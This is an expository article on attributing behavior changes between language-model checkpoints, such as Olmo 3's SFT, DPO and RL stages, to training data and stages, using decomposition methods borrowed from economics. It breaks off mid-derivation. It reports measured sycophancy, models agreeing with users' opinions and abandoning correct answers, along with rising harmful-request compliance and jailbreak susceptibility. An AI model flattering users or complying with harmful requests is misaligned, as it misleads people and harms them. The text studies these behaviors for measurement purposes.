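# Attributing Behavioral Change Between Model Checkpoints to Training Data and Stages

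## What does it mean to attribute a change in behavior to training?

Attributing a behavioral change to training means taking two versions of a large language model that behave differently and working out how much each dataset, objective or stage in the training between them contributed to the difference. Developers train such a model in stages and save copies, called checkpoints, of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Two checkpoints of one model can behave very differently. For example, the earlier one may give instructions for making a weapon while the later one refuses, or the earlier one may correct a user's mistake while the later one agrees with it. Economists have argued for decades about a similar task, dividing a change in wages or inequality among its causes.

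### The training pipeline

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and checkpoints from every training stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe six stages for the 7-billion-parameter version in *Olmo 3*.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model is trained to predict each next token in about 5.9 trillion tokens of text, largely from web crawls and academic PDFs. Midtraining keeps this objective but applies it to 100 billion tokens of selected text, rich in mathematics, code and question answering. A long-context stage of 50 billion tokens then extends the length of text the model can handle. The result is the base model, which continues text well but has had little training in answering requests.

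Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before answering, the developers used about 2.3 million examples, roughly 90,000 of them from safety datasets. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the SFT model as the baseline. For the Think model, the accepted responses came from Qwen3 32B, a strong model, and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model in the same family. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or a judge model scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely.

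This order is common but not universal. Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through SFT, RL, DPO and then a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). Stage names can also be misleading. Olmo's midtraining data already include instructions and reasoning examples, which one would expect to find in SFT. Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers without visible reasoning, starts its SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model.

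A component is anything that receives a share of the change. An analyst has to specify the data involved, how the model was trained on it, and for how long. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the accepted responses alone, the model's average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead ran DPO on the same kind of responses paired with rejected ones, the average rose to 72.9. The 32-billion-parameter Think model's safety score rose from 65.3 before RL to 68.8 after 750 steps, and to 83.6 after 2,300 steps of the same run.

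### The total change and its stage-by-stage sum

To speak of shares, one needs a number to divide. Let B be a behavior measure, a fixed test that assigns a number to a checkpoint, such as the percentage of harmful requests it complies with. The total change is

B(after) − B(before).

Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the change between neighboring checkpoints in the same way, and speak of a behavioral shift only when it exceeds a threshold that suits the measure and the application. Suppose that three stages turn a base model M0 into M1, M2 and finally M3. Then

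B(M3) − B(M0) = [B(M1) − B(M0)] + [B(M2) − B(M1)] + [B(M3) − B(M2)].

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, provide numbers to try this on. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and adopt their views, at the released checkpoints of three open models. Their percentages for Olmo 3 7B, with the changes worked out, are these:

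| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | RL | Change by stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +8.0, +2.2, +11.7 | +21.9 |
| Abandons a correct answer under pushback | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | −17.9, +3.3, +4.1 | −10.5 |

Both rows add up, as they must, although sycophancy rises in one and falls in the other. The parts would also sum to the total for four checkpoints of four unrelated models, so the sum is no evidence that anyone has found the causes.

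The middle term, B(M2) − B(M1), is the causal effect of continuing with DPO rather than stopping after SFT, for this particular SFT model. DPO could have a different effect on a model with a different history, and its effect on the final model, after RL, could also differ.

The effect of a training stage can depend on the training that came before it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text, then put all six through identical SFT and DPO. After SFT, the copy trained on ordinary web text and the copy trained on safety text were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. The same DPO then cut refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and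 by 24.0 in the safety copy, averaged over three runs. A stage-by-stage sum would therefore attribute two quite different losses to the same DPO, and the scores after SFT would not have predicted the gap. The experiment is strong evidence that this dependence exists, but it is less of a guide to how large the dependence is in finished models. When Lu and colleagues inserted the same amount of text after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion, the gap shrank to about half a point.

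The effect of a training stage depends on the model it starts from, which is easier to see when the starting models differ visibly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to produce eleven versions of one model, with survey answers ranging from always matching the Republican majority to almost always matching the Democratic one. DPO on a politically balanced dataset left each version close to where it had started, whereas a second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all of them near the middle. Liu and colleagues compare five training sequences because, they say, studying only one cannot separate the effect of the current stage from effects inherited from earlier ones. *From SFT to RL* (2026) reports that DPO works better after more extensive SFT in models that look for security flaws in code.

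### Onset, counterfactual and blame

People who ask where a behavior came from may be asking at which stage it appeared, what the final model would have done without some component, or who or what is to blame.

Onset is the easiest to establish because it requires only checkpoints and a measure of the behavior. Yang and colleagues did this for sycophancy, which many researchers had attributed to preference training (DPO and similar methods). In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the score found after preference training, so most of the sycophancy was in place before that stage. Yang and colleagues separate when the behavior emerges from why. To investigate why, they scored the training data by how strongly it activates an internal pattern linked to sycophancy, and they describe these scores as suggestive, not as causal proof.

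A counterfactual claim needs more evidence than when a behavior first appeared. Sycophancy that is present after SFT might have faded during later training if the DPO data had not sustained it, and a behavior that first appears during RL might depend on examples from SFT. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore list locating an onset and testing a cause by intervention as separate requirements for a good explanation. Even when the stage is correctly identified, the data responsible may remain unknown. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines a rise in sycophancy that earlier work had found during Olmo 3's DPO stage. The paper did not find a sycophantic signal in the DPO data, and removing 30,000 pairs selected by its detector reduced the behavior only slightly.

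Assigning blame requires judgments that can't be made from training runs alone, such as who chose the data and who could have foreseen the result. Yang and colleagues argue that if sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, developers' decisions about data may bear more responsibility than users' preferences. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence about stages does little to support it. Most of Olmo 3's preference pairs matched a strong model's response with a weak model's, and no user chose between them. If DPO had turned out to be the main source of sycophancy there, the developers who built the pairs would still have been responsible.

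### Potential outcomes and the notation v(S)

Statisticians commonly make counterfactual questions exact by defining the causal effect of a treatment as the difference between two potential outcomes, the result with the treatment and the result without it. Only one of these occurs in a given case, so the other has to come from an experiment or an estimate. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to training, with a training stage as the treatment. The stage's effect is the final model's performance minus the performance of the model that would have resulted if the stage's updates had not happened and all other steps had gone ahead.

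Attributing a change to several components requires comparing more than two outcomes. Let v(S) be the behavior measure of a model trained with only the components in the set S, in their usual order. If the components are SFT, DPO and RL, there are eight possible sets, from the empty set (the base model) to all three. The total change is v({SFT, DPO, RL}) − v(∅). The stage-by-stage sum uses only four of the eight values, those for the checkpoints the developer actually produced. The leave-one-out effect of DPO, which is the change in the final model when DPO alone is missing, also requires v({SFT, RL}). The usual pipeline never produces that model, so finding this value requires a counterfactual run or an estimate of its result.

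Ettinger and colleagues did carry it out, to decide whether DPO was worth keeping. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, their 7B Think model scored as follows:

- v({SFT}) = 45.8
- v({SFT, DPO}) = 48.6
- v({SFT, RL}) = 42.7
- v({SFT, DPO, RL}) = 50.2

RL lowers the GPQA score by 3.1 points when it follows SFT directly and raises it by 1.6 when it follows DPO. DPO adds 2.8 points if we compare models before RL and 7.5 if we compare them after. The difference, 4.7 points in both cases, is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Because of it, a component's share can depend on the order in which an analyst counts the components. These figures deserve some caution because they come from single runs, GPQA scores vary by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation) between repeated evaluations, and the developers filtered the RL prompts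 separately for each starting model. On the average of ten benchmarks, the interaction almost disappears, with RL adding 1.8 points after SFT and 1.4 after DPO.

The notation v(S) leaves some decisions to the analyst. Some sets barely make sense. Liu and colleagues always began with SFT because without it their models would not reliably answer with an option number, which both the later stages and the test required. Other sets have no definite value until the analyst describes the component in more detail. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Olmo 3 that had gone straight from the base model to RL. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test. The rate was 10.3% after RL on instruction-following tasks and 55.7% after RL on general data. v({RL}) could therefore be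 higher or lower than the base model's value, depending on the data. Since training also involves chance, v(S) is best understood as an average over repeated runs.

The definition of v(S) does not specify how to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues define the effect of a stage first, then note that any estimator of it can be used. Their own estimator uses the record of the original run to approximate the effect of skipping a stage, without retraining. Separating the definition from the estimator is useful because errors in each need different remedies. A noisy estimate of the right quantity improves with more runs or a better approximation. But an analyst who wants to know how the final model would behave without DPO, and who reports B(M2) − B(M1), has estimated the wrong quantity, and more precise measurement would not correct that.

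### Who needs an answer

Developers who want to repair a model need to compare the current training recipe with one they could actually run, perhaps without a suspect dataset or with a shorter RL stage. Knowing the onset of the behavior helps them decide where to look first. Developers who build on someone else's checkpoint need to predict how it will respond to further training. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a model was last trained on, because its scores may not be enough to predict this.

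Outside evaluators can usually study only the checkpoints a developer releases. Ciaperoni and colleagues connect their task to the European Union's AI Act, which strengthens requirements for transparency and traceability in areas such as recruitment, credit and insurance. Meeting those requirements after a model update takes evidence of what changed and why, and released checkpoints can provide some of it. Latif and colleagues found that the unsafe rate of Olmo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after Instruct SFT, rose during DPO, and ended at 3.9% after RL. About 30 points of the 36-point drop came before Instruct SFT, which started from the Think SFT checkpoint, where the rate was already 8.9%. An evaluator who didn't know the pipeline could credit the whole drop to the Instruct SFT data.

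Courts, regulators and business partners who assign responsibility face the greatest difficulty when several organizations contribute to one model. The Tülu 3 models, for instance, are built on a base model from Meta whose pretraining data are not public. Zhang and colleagues warn that attribution scores could be used to place blame unfairly in such collaborations. Suppose that two firms each supply a dataset, and that a model complies with 20% of harmful requests if it has trained on both datasets and with none if it has trained on either alone. Removing either firm's data would eliminate the problem, so each leave-one-out effect is 20 points, and together they come to 40, twice the change to be explained. All four values of v(S) are known exactly, but these values do not determine how to divide the 20 points between the firms. That requires a decomposition, which is a rule for turning the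 values into shares, and different rules give different shares.

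## How is the change itself measured?

In the two-firm example, we knew every value of v(S) exactly. In practice, each value comes from a test with its own biases and random error, and any rule that divides the change passes these on to the shares.

Two tests of the same behavior can give different results. Latif and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B with harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Between the end of SFT and the end of RL, the Think model's unsafe rate fell from 8.9% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench but rose from 13.8% to 15.3% on AILuminate. Both changes are small, and chance may explain them. The Instruct model's unsafe rate rose on both tests over the same period, by 0.9 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.0 on AILuminate.

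### Values and refusal in Olmo 3

A test may also measure something other than what its name suggests. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels examined how the values that Olmo 3 7B Instruct expresses change over post-training. They compared five checkpoints: the base model, Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO and RL. Their test has 43,960 queries, each of which implicitly sets two of 265 values against each other. Each query has a rubric of 14 sample responses, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favoring each of the two values. A judge model uses the rubric to score Olmo's answer from 0 to 6 on each value, and the value with the higher score wins.

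A Bradley-Terry model, which can also rank players from the results of their matches, then turns the wins and losses into a score s for each value, such that

P(value i beats value j) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)].

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. A value can therefore fall because the model favors it less or because other values have risen, and the test cannot show all 265 values weakening together.

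Safety-related values, such as responsiveness to trauma and appropriateness for the user's age, rose during Instruct SFT and fell during DPO. The changes were smaller in Think SFT and smallest in RL, perhaps because the RL stage rewarded verifiable answers and involved no further preference training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that performance on two separate safety benchmarks, HarmBench and XSTest, also got worse during DPO.

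However, Sun and colleagues found that most of the value change during DPO came from a reduced tendency to refuse. For some values, the sample responses at the top of the scale are mostly refusals. A model that declines to reproduce a protected text, for example, scores highly on respect for intellectual property. When a model refuses less often, its scores on all such values fall, whether or not the values themselves have changed. If an analyst divided the change in "trauma responsiveness" among Olmo's stages, the result would largely reflect a change in refusal.

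Sun and colleagues tried to remove this confounder by using new queries that another model had answered without refusing, and rubrics that contain no refusals. The value changes still correlated with refusal, though less strongly, which suggests a broader safety tendency that shifts many values together. The rise during SFT may also have happened because the base model was just learning to act as an assistant. Distinguishing this from a learned trait requires a separate test.

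Control questions can expose a general tendency of this kind. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed the internal activity of Olmo 3.1 32B and asked the model whether it detected a disturbance. The model answered yes less often after DPO. Its yes answers fell even more on control questions with no correct answer, but did not fall on questions whose correct answer was yes. DPO had therefore made the model more inclined to say no whenever the answer was unclear, rather than teaching it to deny what it detected. In tests of refusal, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones could serve as the control.

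### Matched comparisons and placebos

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that the difference between two checkpoints needs explaining, and that studying either one alone cannot explain it. They require both to be tested on the same prompts under the same settings. To illustrate their threshold for a behavioral shift, they describe three successive versions of a medical assistant, which tell users with urgent symptoms to call for help 80%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, only the 70-point drop between the second and third versions counts as a shift.

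A fifty-point threshold seems far too lenient for emergency advice, since a fall from 90% to 45% would not count as a shift. The definition also complicates decomposition because it applies to neighboring checkpoints. A model that lost 30 points in each of two stages would show no shift at either, despite losing 60 points overall. It is safer to apply the threshold to the total change and then divide all of it among the stages, including the small parts.

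Measuring the change also requires a placebo control, which separates the effect of particular data from generic drift, the change that almost any further training would cause. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used such a control in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on ordinary questions with human-written answers, after which it complied with many more harmful requests. Repeating the training with the same questions but the model's own answers did much less damage, and on one dataset the model became slightly safer after the first pass. Most of the damage therefore came from the human-written answers rather than from further training itself.

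A random reward can play the same role in RL. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and used RL to correct their answer format. The share of answers missing the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards showed no improvement.

Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate their framework with a small model that gives harmful medical advice after fine-tuning. When they replaced the activity in one of its late layers with the original model's, its answers to 15 prompts became more similar in meaning to the original's. This is some evidence that the layer is involved. But similarity to the original only indirectly measures whether the advice is safe, and the experiment has no placebo run.

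A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores both checkpoints. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 small models with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The judge put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but an audit of its labels lowered the estimate to 27.8% because the judge had missed many refusals.

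A judge's error rate does little to distort the share of the change attributed to each part of training if it is constant across checkpoints. Suppose a judge mistakes a fraction f of refusals for compliance and makes no other errors. If the true compliance rate is p, the measured rate is p + f(1 − p), so every measured change is (1 − f) times the true one, and their proportions stay the same. The shares can be wrong when f differs between checkpoints. Suppose true compliance stays at 20% while a training stage makes the model's refusals longer and softer, so that f rises from 10% to 30%. The measured rate then rises from 28% to 44%, and a decomposition would wrongly attribute 16 points of new misbehavior to that stage.

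Many tests also need a cutoff for what counts as misbehavior. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tried cutoffs from 50 to 90 for calling a response misaligned. The misalignment rates changed, but the direction of change after fine-tuning stayed the same across four models and three tasks. A consistent direction is enough to show that fine-tuning had an effect, but dividing that effect among training data or stages also requires knowing its size.

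### Percentage points or odds

Even with a perfect judge, the size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of responses, and components A and B each multiply the odds of misbehavior by four. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so they start at 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Either component alone raises them to 0.211, a rate of 17.4%. Both together raise them to 0.842, a rate of 45.7%.

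| Scale | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 5.0% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 45.7% | +15.9 points |
| Rate relative to neither | 1 | 3.48 | 3.48 | 9.14 | × 0.76 |
| Log-odds | −2.94 | −1.56 | −1.56 | −0.17 | 0 |

Medical statisticians meet the same problem when they test two treatments in one trial. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction in percentage points as

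p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀,

where p₁₁ is the rate with both treatments, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the rates with one, and p₀₀ the rate with neither. For ratios of rates the interaction is p₁₁p₀₀/(p₁₀p₀₁), and a value of 1 means that there is none. By these definitions A and B reinforce each other in percentage points, partly offset each other in ratios, and act independently in log-odds, all on the same four rates. Nor can we expect to find that two real causes are free of interaction on every scale. If both factors affect the outcome, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, the effect of one will vary with the other in differences, in ratios, or in both.

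Economists face a version of this problem when they estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes in places that adopted it with changes in places that did not. The method assumes that, without the policy, average outcomes in both groups would have changed in parallel. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) notes that this assumption can hold for the logarithm of an outcome but not for the outcome itself, or the reverse. It holds on every increasing scale only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of untreated outcomes, which is much more demanding than parallel averages.

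Some findings don't depend on the scale. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, DPO reduced refusal more in the web copy than in the safety copy. Because the two copies started with nearly equal refusal rates, the web copy's drop is larger on any sensible scale. An interaction that reverses the sign of an effect also doesn't depend on the scale. RL lowered Olmo's GPQA score when applied after SFT but raised it when applied after DPO, and any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also preserves that reversal.

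When the scale matters, it should suit the purpose. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many more harmful answers users will receive. Log-odds are better for testing whether two datasets act independently when rates are close to 0% or 100% and have little room to fall or rise further, but they are undefined if a model never misbehaves in the test. It's best to choose the scale before seeing the results, since an analyst who chooses afterwards can often make an interaction appear or disappear.

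### Sampling error

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error in a test result. Data noise arises because the test uses a limited number of prompts, and prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Their variances add up to the total variance. Averaging many answers to each prompt reduces prediction noise, but only more prompts can reduce data noise.

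A rate p measured from n independent responses has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n], which is 5 points for 100 responses and a rate of 50%. The difference between two such checkpoints has a standard error of 7.1 points, because the variances add. An interaction is a difference of differences across four models, so its standard error is 10 points and its 95% interval extends almost 20 points in each direction.

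For components A and B, with 100 responses from each of the four models, the standard error is

√[(0.0475 + 0.1437 + 0.1437 + 0.2482)/100] ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 points. The interaction of 15.9 points then has a 95% interval from about 1 to 31. In log-odds the estimate is zero with a standard error of about 0.62, so the data would be compatible with an interaction that multiplies the odds by 3.4 or divides them by as much. A hundred responses per model can barely detect the interaction on one scale and cannot rule out a large one on the other. Halving these errors takes four times as many responses.

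Giving every model the same prompts makes smaller differences detectable, because models tend to do badly on the same prompts. The analyst computes the difference, or the difference of differences, for each prompt and estimates the error from the spread of those values. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if the analyst ignores this pairing by prompt. With pairing and averaging over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough.

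The same arithmetic applies to the GPQA interaction of 4.7 points in Olmo 3. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 1.5 points, the interaction has a standard error of 3 points, and its 95% interval includes zero. The reversal of RL's effect doesn't depend on the choice of scale, but a second measurement might not reproduce it.

### Variation between training runs

Sampling more responses makes one checkpoint's score more precise, but it doesn't show how the score would differ if the same recipe were run again with a different random seed, which controls chance elements such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each of their models with different seeds. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. The test had 440 requests, so sampling error is about 2 points at most for each rate and is unlikely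 to explain the whole gap. Compliance rose substantially above the starting model's in every case, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Seed variation can be larger than the effects being studied. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model three times with the same recipe, the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of reasoning in Greek. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe. But all three models reasoned in Greek throughout, so seed variation has to be estimated separately for each behavior. RL runs also vary, which makes it harder to trace a change to a particular reward.

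To estimate the sources of variation in safety behavior, Chang and colleagues took models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training under two seeds. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety training seed for 19%, though the intervals around these figures are wide. Estimating a dataset's average from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between datasets. Comparing two datasets using one model each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time. With three pretraining runs per dataset, the standard error fell to 1.99 points.

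This variation does not affect the total change between two released checkpoints, because both models are fixed and the only uncertainty is measurement error. It does matter when estimating the effect of DPO, because a counterfactual run without DPO differs from the original in its random events as well as its data, and a single such run cannot separate their effects.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate how many runs a comparison of two recipes would need. To detect a difference Δ at the 5% level with 90% power, when scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, each recipe needs about

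n = 2[(1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ]²

runs. With their σ of 4.4 points, itself a rough estimate from three runs, their largest effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They could not afford either. An interaction requires four recipes, and its variance is twice that of a simple difference, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting an interaction of 6.3 points would take about 21 runs of each recipe, or 84 in all, compared with 22 for the simple difference.

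## Why does a component's share depend on the order of counting?

Suppose a developer has enough runs and responses to measure every value of v(S) almost exactly. A model complies with 10% of harmful requests before training on either of two datasets, 14% after training on dataset A alone, 12% after dataset B alone, and 40% after both. An analyst can divide the total change of 30 percentage points by starting from the original model, adding the datasets one at a time, and assigning each dataset the change that follows its addition. If A comes first, A gets 4 points (14 − 10) and B gets 26 (40 − 14). If B comes first, B gets 2 points (12 − 10) and A gets 28 (40 − 12).

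Both divisions use the same four models and add up to 30 points, but A accounts for 13% of the change in one and 93% in the other. This is counting-order dependence, which economists call path dependence. It comes only from the calculation, because changing the counting order doesn't change any model. Whether training on B before A would produce a different model is a separate question.

### The disagreement equals the interaction

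A's share is v({A}) − v(∅) when A comes first and v({A, B}) − v({B}) when it comes last. The difference between the two is

[v({A, B}) − v({B})] − [v({A}) − v(∅)] = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅).

The right-hand side is the interaction, which is 40 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 24 points. Swapping A and B leaves the interaction unchanged, so B's share also differs by 24 points between the two orders. The dataset counted first gets only its separate effect, and the one counted last gets its separate effect plus the entire interaction.

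*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) illustrates how arbitrary this dependence on order is with a cup of instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. A sequential count attributes the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient is added second.

When two datasets have much the same effect, the one counted first gets a larger share of the change. Suppose either of two safety datasets alone would cut harmful compliance from 40% to 10%, and both together would cut it to 8%. The first one counted gets 30 percentage points of the reduction and the other gets 2. The order can even determine whether a component appears to help or harm, as with RL and Olmo 3's GPQA score.

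A component's share depends only on which components the analyst has already added, not on their order. With three components, A's share can take up to four values, because the analyst may already have added neither B nor C, only B, only C, or both. With n components, there are n! orders and up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ different shares for each component. Order makes no difference to any of the shares only if each component adds the same amount regardless of which others are already present. In that case the effects are additive, meaning that v(S) is v(∅) plus a fixed amount for each component in S.

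The same condition applies to quantities that change continuously, such as the amount of each kind of data. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves that each factor's share of a change is independent of the path exactly when all the mixed partial derivatives are zero, meaning that the effect of a small change in one factor never depends on the level of another. An outcome can therefore be strongly nonlinear, such as x² + y³, and still give x and y the same shares on every path. If the outcome is xy and both factors rise from 0 to 1, one after the other, the factor raised second gets all the credit.

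Interactions depend on the scale, so the effect of counting order does too. Switching to log-odds doesn't remove this effect in the example above, where A still gets 21% of the change if it is counted first and 89% if it is counted last.

### Wage inequality and path dependence

Economists met this problem when they tried to explain why wages had become more unequal. In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) attributed a significant share of the rise in US wage inequality between 1979 and 1988 to the falling real value of the minimum wage, which was particularly important for women, and the decline of unions, which affected men most.

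Their method, reweighting, estimates what the wage distribution would have been if some factor had stayed at its earlier level. Suppose 30% of workers with a certain education, experience and industry belonged to a union in 1979, and 20% did in 1988. The analyst gives each union member in the 1988 data a weight of 30/20, or 1.5, and each nonmember a weight of 70/80, or 0.875. Union members then make up 30% of the group again, while its education, experience and industry stay as they were in 1988. After doing this for every group, the analyst recalculates inequality and attributes the difference to the decline of unions.

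A sequential decomposition extends this to several factors by changing them one at a time and keeping each change, until the whole distribution has changed. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) explains why the result depends on the order. Suppose unions have an especially large effect on wages in manufacturing. The decline in union membership between 1980 and 2000 will then appear more important if the mix of industries is held at its 1980 level than at its 2000 level, when fewer people worked in manufacturing. An analyst who updates union membership before industry will therefore attribute more of the change to unions than one who updates industry first.

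Analysts can avoid choosing an order by changing each factor alone and then restoring it, but Fortin and colleagues warn that the resulting shares are unlikely to add up to the total unless the model is linear. They also describe a reweighting method that puts every factor last in turn, by comparing the result of changing all the factors with the result of changing all but one. This is the same idea as a leave-one-out effect. It doesn't depend on the order either, but again the shares don't add up, and Fortin and colleagues describe the discrepancy as an interaction that is hard to interpret. Applied to datasets A and B, these rules give the following results in percentage points:

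| Rule | A | B | Sum | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add A, then B | 4 | 26 | 30 | 0 |
| Add B, then A | 28 | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Each dataset alone | 4 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Each dataset last | 28 | 26 | 54 | −24 |

Each of these rules gives either shares that depend on the order or shares that don't add up to the total. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (2012) uses shares that don't add up and reports the interaction as a separate term, which here gives 4 points for A, 2 for B and 24 for their interaction. For two datasets this is probably the best summary, because it loses no information and doesn't assign the 24 points to either dataset. But the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of components, reaching 57 with six.

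*Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) divides the growth of the electric car market between 2015 and 2024 among six factors, including quality, battery costs, subsidies and the variety of models on sale. Variety receives much more credit when it is counted last, because by then the cars in the simulated market are already better and their batteries cheaper. The study therefore averages each factor's contribution over all 720 possible orders.

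### Gelbach's formula

Researchers often run into the same problem without setting out to decompose anything. To find out why one group earns more than another, they regress wages on group membership, add covariates such as education or occupation one at a time, and attribute each fall in the estimated gap to the covariate just added. Gelbach's *When Do Covariates Matter?* (2016) shows that this is unreliable when the covariates are correlated, and demonstrates the problem using a large US survey.

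*How much do Covariates Matter?*, a guide to the PyFixest statistical software package, works through an example with 4,165 observations from another US survey. Before any adjustment, men earn 0.474 log points more than women, or about 60% more. Adding six covariates to the regression reduces the gap to 0.410, so together they explain 0.064. The table divides this amount among the covariates by counting them in two orders and by using a formula that Gelbach derived. The first order follows the table's rows, from education down to ethnicity, and the second moves ethnicity to the front.

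| Covariate | Ethnicity last | Ethnicity first | Gelbach's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.000 | −0.014 | 0.001 |
| Experience | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Occupation | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Industry | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Year | −0.004 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Ethnicity | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.023 |

Ethnicity explains 0.038 of the gap if it is added first but only 0.022 if it is added last. Education explains none of the gap in one order and widens it in the other. Negative entries mean that adding the covariate makes the estimated gap larger.

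Gelbach's formula avoids the choice of order by taking every coefficient from the full regression. Let Γₖ be the difference between men and women in the average value of covariate k, and let βₖ be the coefficient on that covariate when all the others are also in the regression. Its contribution is

δₖ = Γₖβₖ,

and the contributions add up exactly to the fall in the gap:

gap without covariates − gap with all covariates = Σₖ Γₖβₖ.

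This follows from the standard formula for omitted variable bias, which gives the change in a coefficient when a linear regression leaves out relevant variables.

The order dependence came from coefficients that change with the covariates included, as the ethnicity figures illustrate. The survey has two ethnic categories, and the share of men in the higher-paid one was about 17 percentage points greater than the share of women. When ethnicity is the only covariate, its coefficient is 0.227, partly because it also picks up differences in education and other omitted covariates. The coefficient falls to 0.133 when all the covariates are included. Multiplying 0.17 by these two coefficients gives approximately 0.038 and 0.023, the figures in the second and third columns.

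The wage equation in this example has no interactions, but its covariates are correlated, so what one of them explains depends on which others are already in the regression. A researcher who regressed the harmful compliance of many released models on features of their training would have the same problem, since developers who put more safety data into SFT may also put more into preference training. Gelbach's formula could help there, but it can't resolve the example of A and B, where the four values come from controlled runs and the order matters because the datasets interact in their effect on the model.

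### What linearity would require of a network

The formula works because a linear regression gives each covariate one coefficient, which stays the same whatever values the other covariates take. To carry it over to training, each dataset would need a fixed effect on behavior that did not depend on the other datasets. We can impose this on the example by fitting the equation

compliance = c + αa + βb,

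where a and b equal 1 if the model trained on A or B and 0 otherwise. The best fit by least squares is c = 4, α = 16 and β = 14. These shares add up to 30 points and don't depend on any order. However, the equation predicts compliance rates of 4%, 20%, 18% and 34% where the true rates are 10%, 14%, 12% and 40%. It misses all four by 6 points and greatly overstates what either dataset does alone. Adding a term for the product ab makes the fit exact, but the coefficients are then 4, 2 and 24, and the equation assigns the last one to neither dataset.

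A network could behave approximately linearly if training changed it only a little. Let θ₀ be its initial parameters, f(θ) its compliance rate with parameters θ, and a and b now the changes that A and B would each make to θ₀ alone. If training on both simply added the two changes together, the interaction would be approximately

f(θ₀ + a + b) − f(θ₀ + a) − f(θ₀ + b) + f(θ₀) ≈ aᵀHb,

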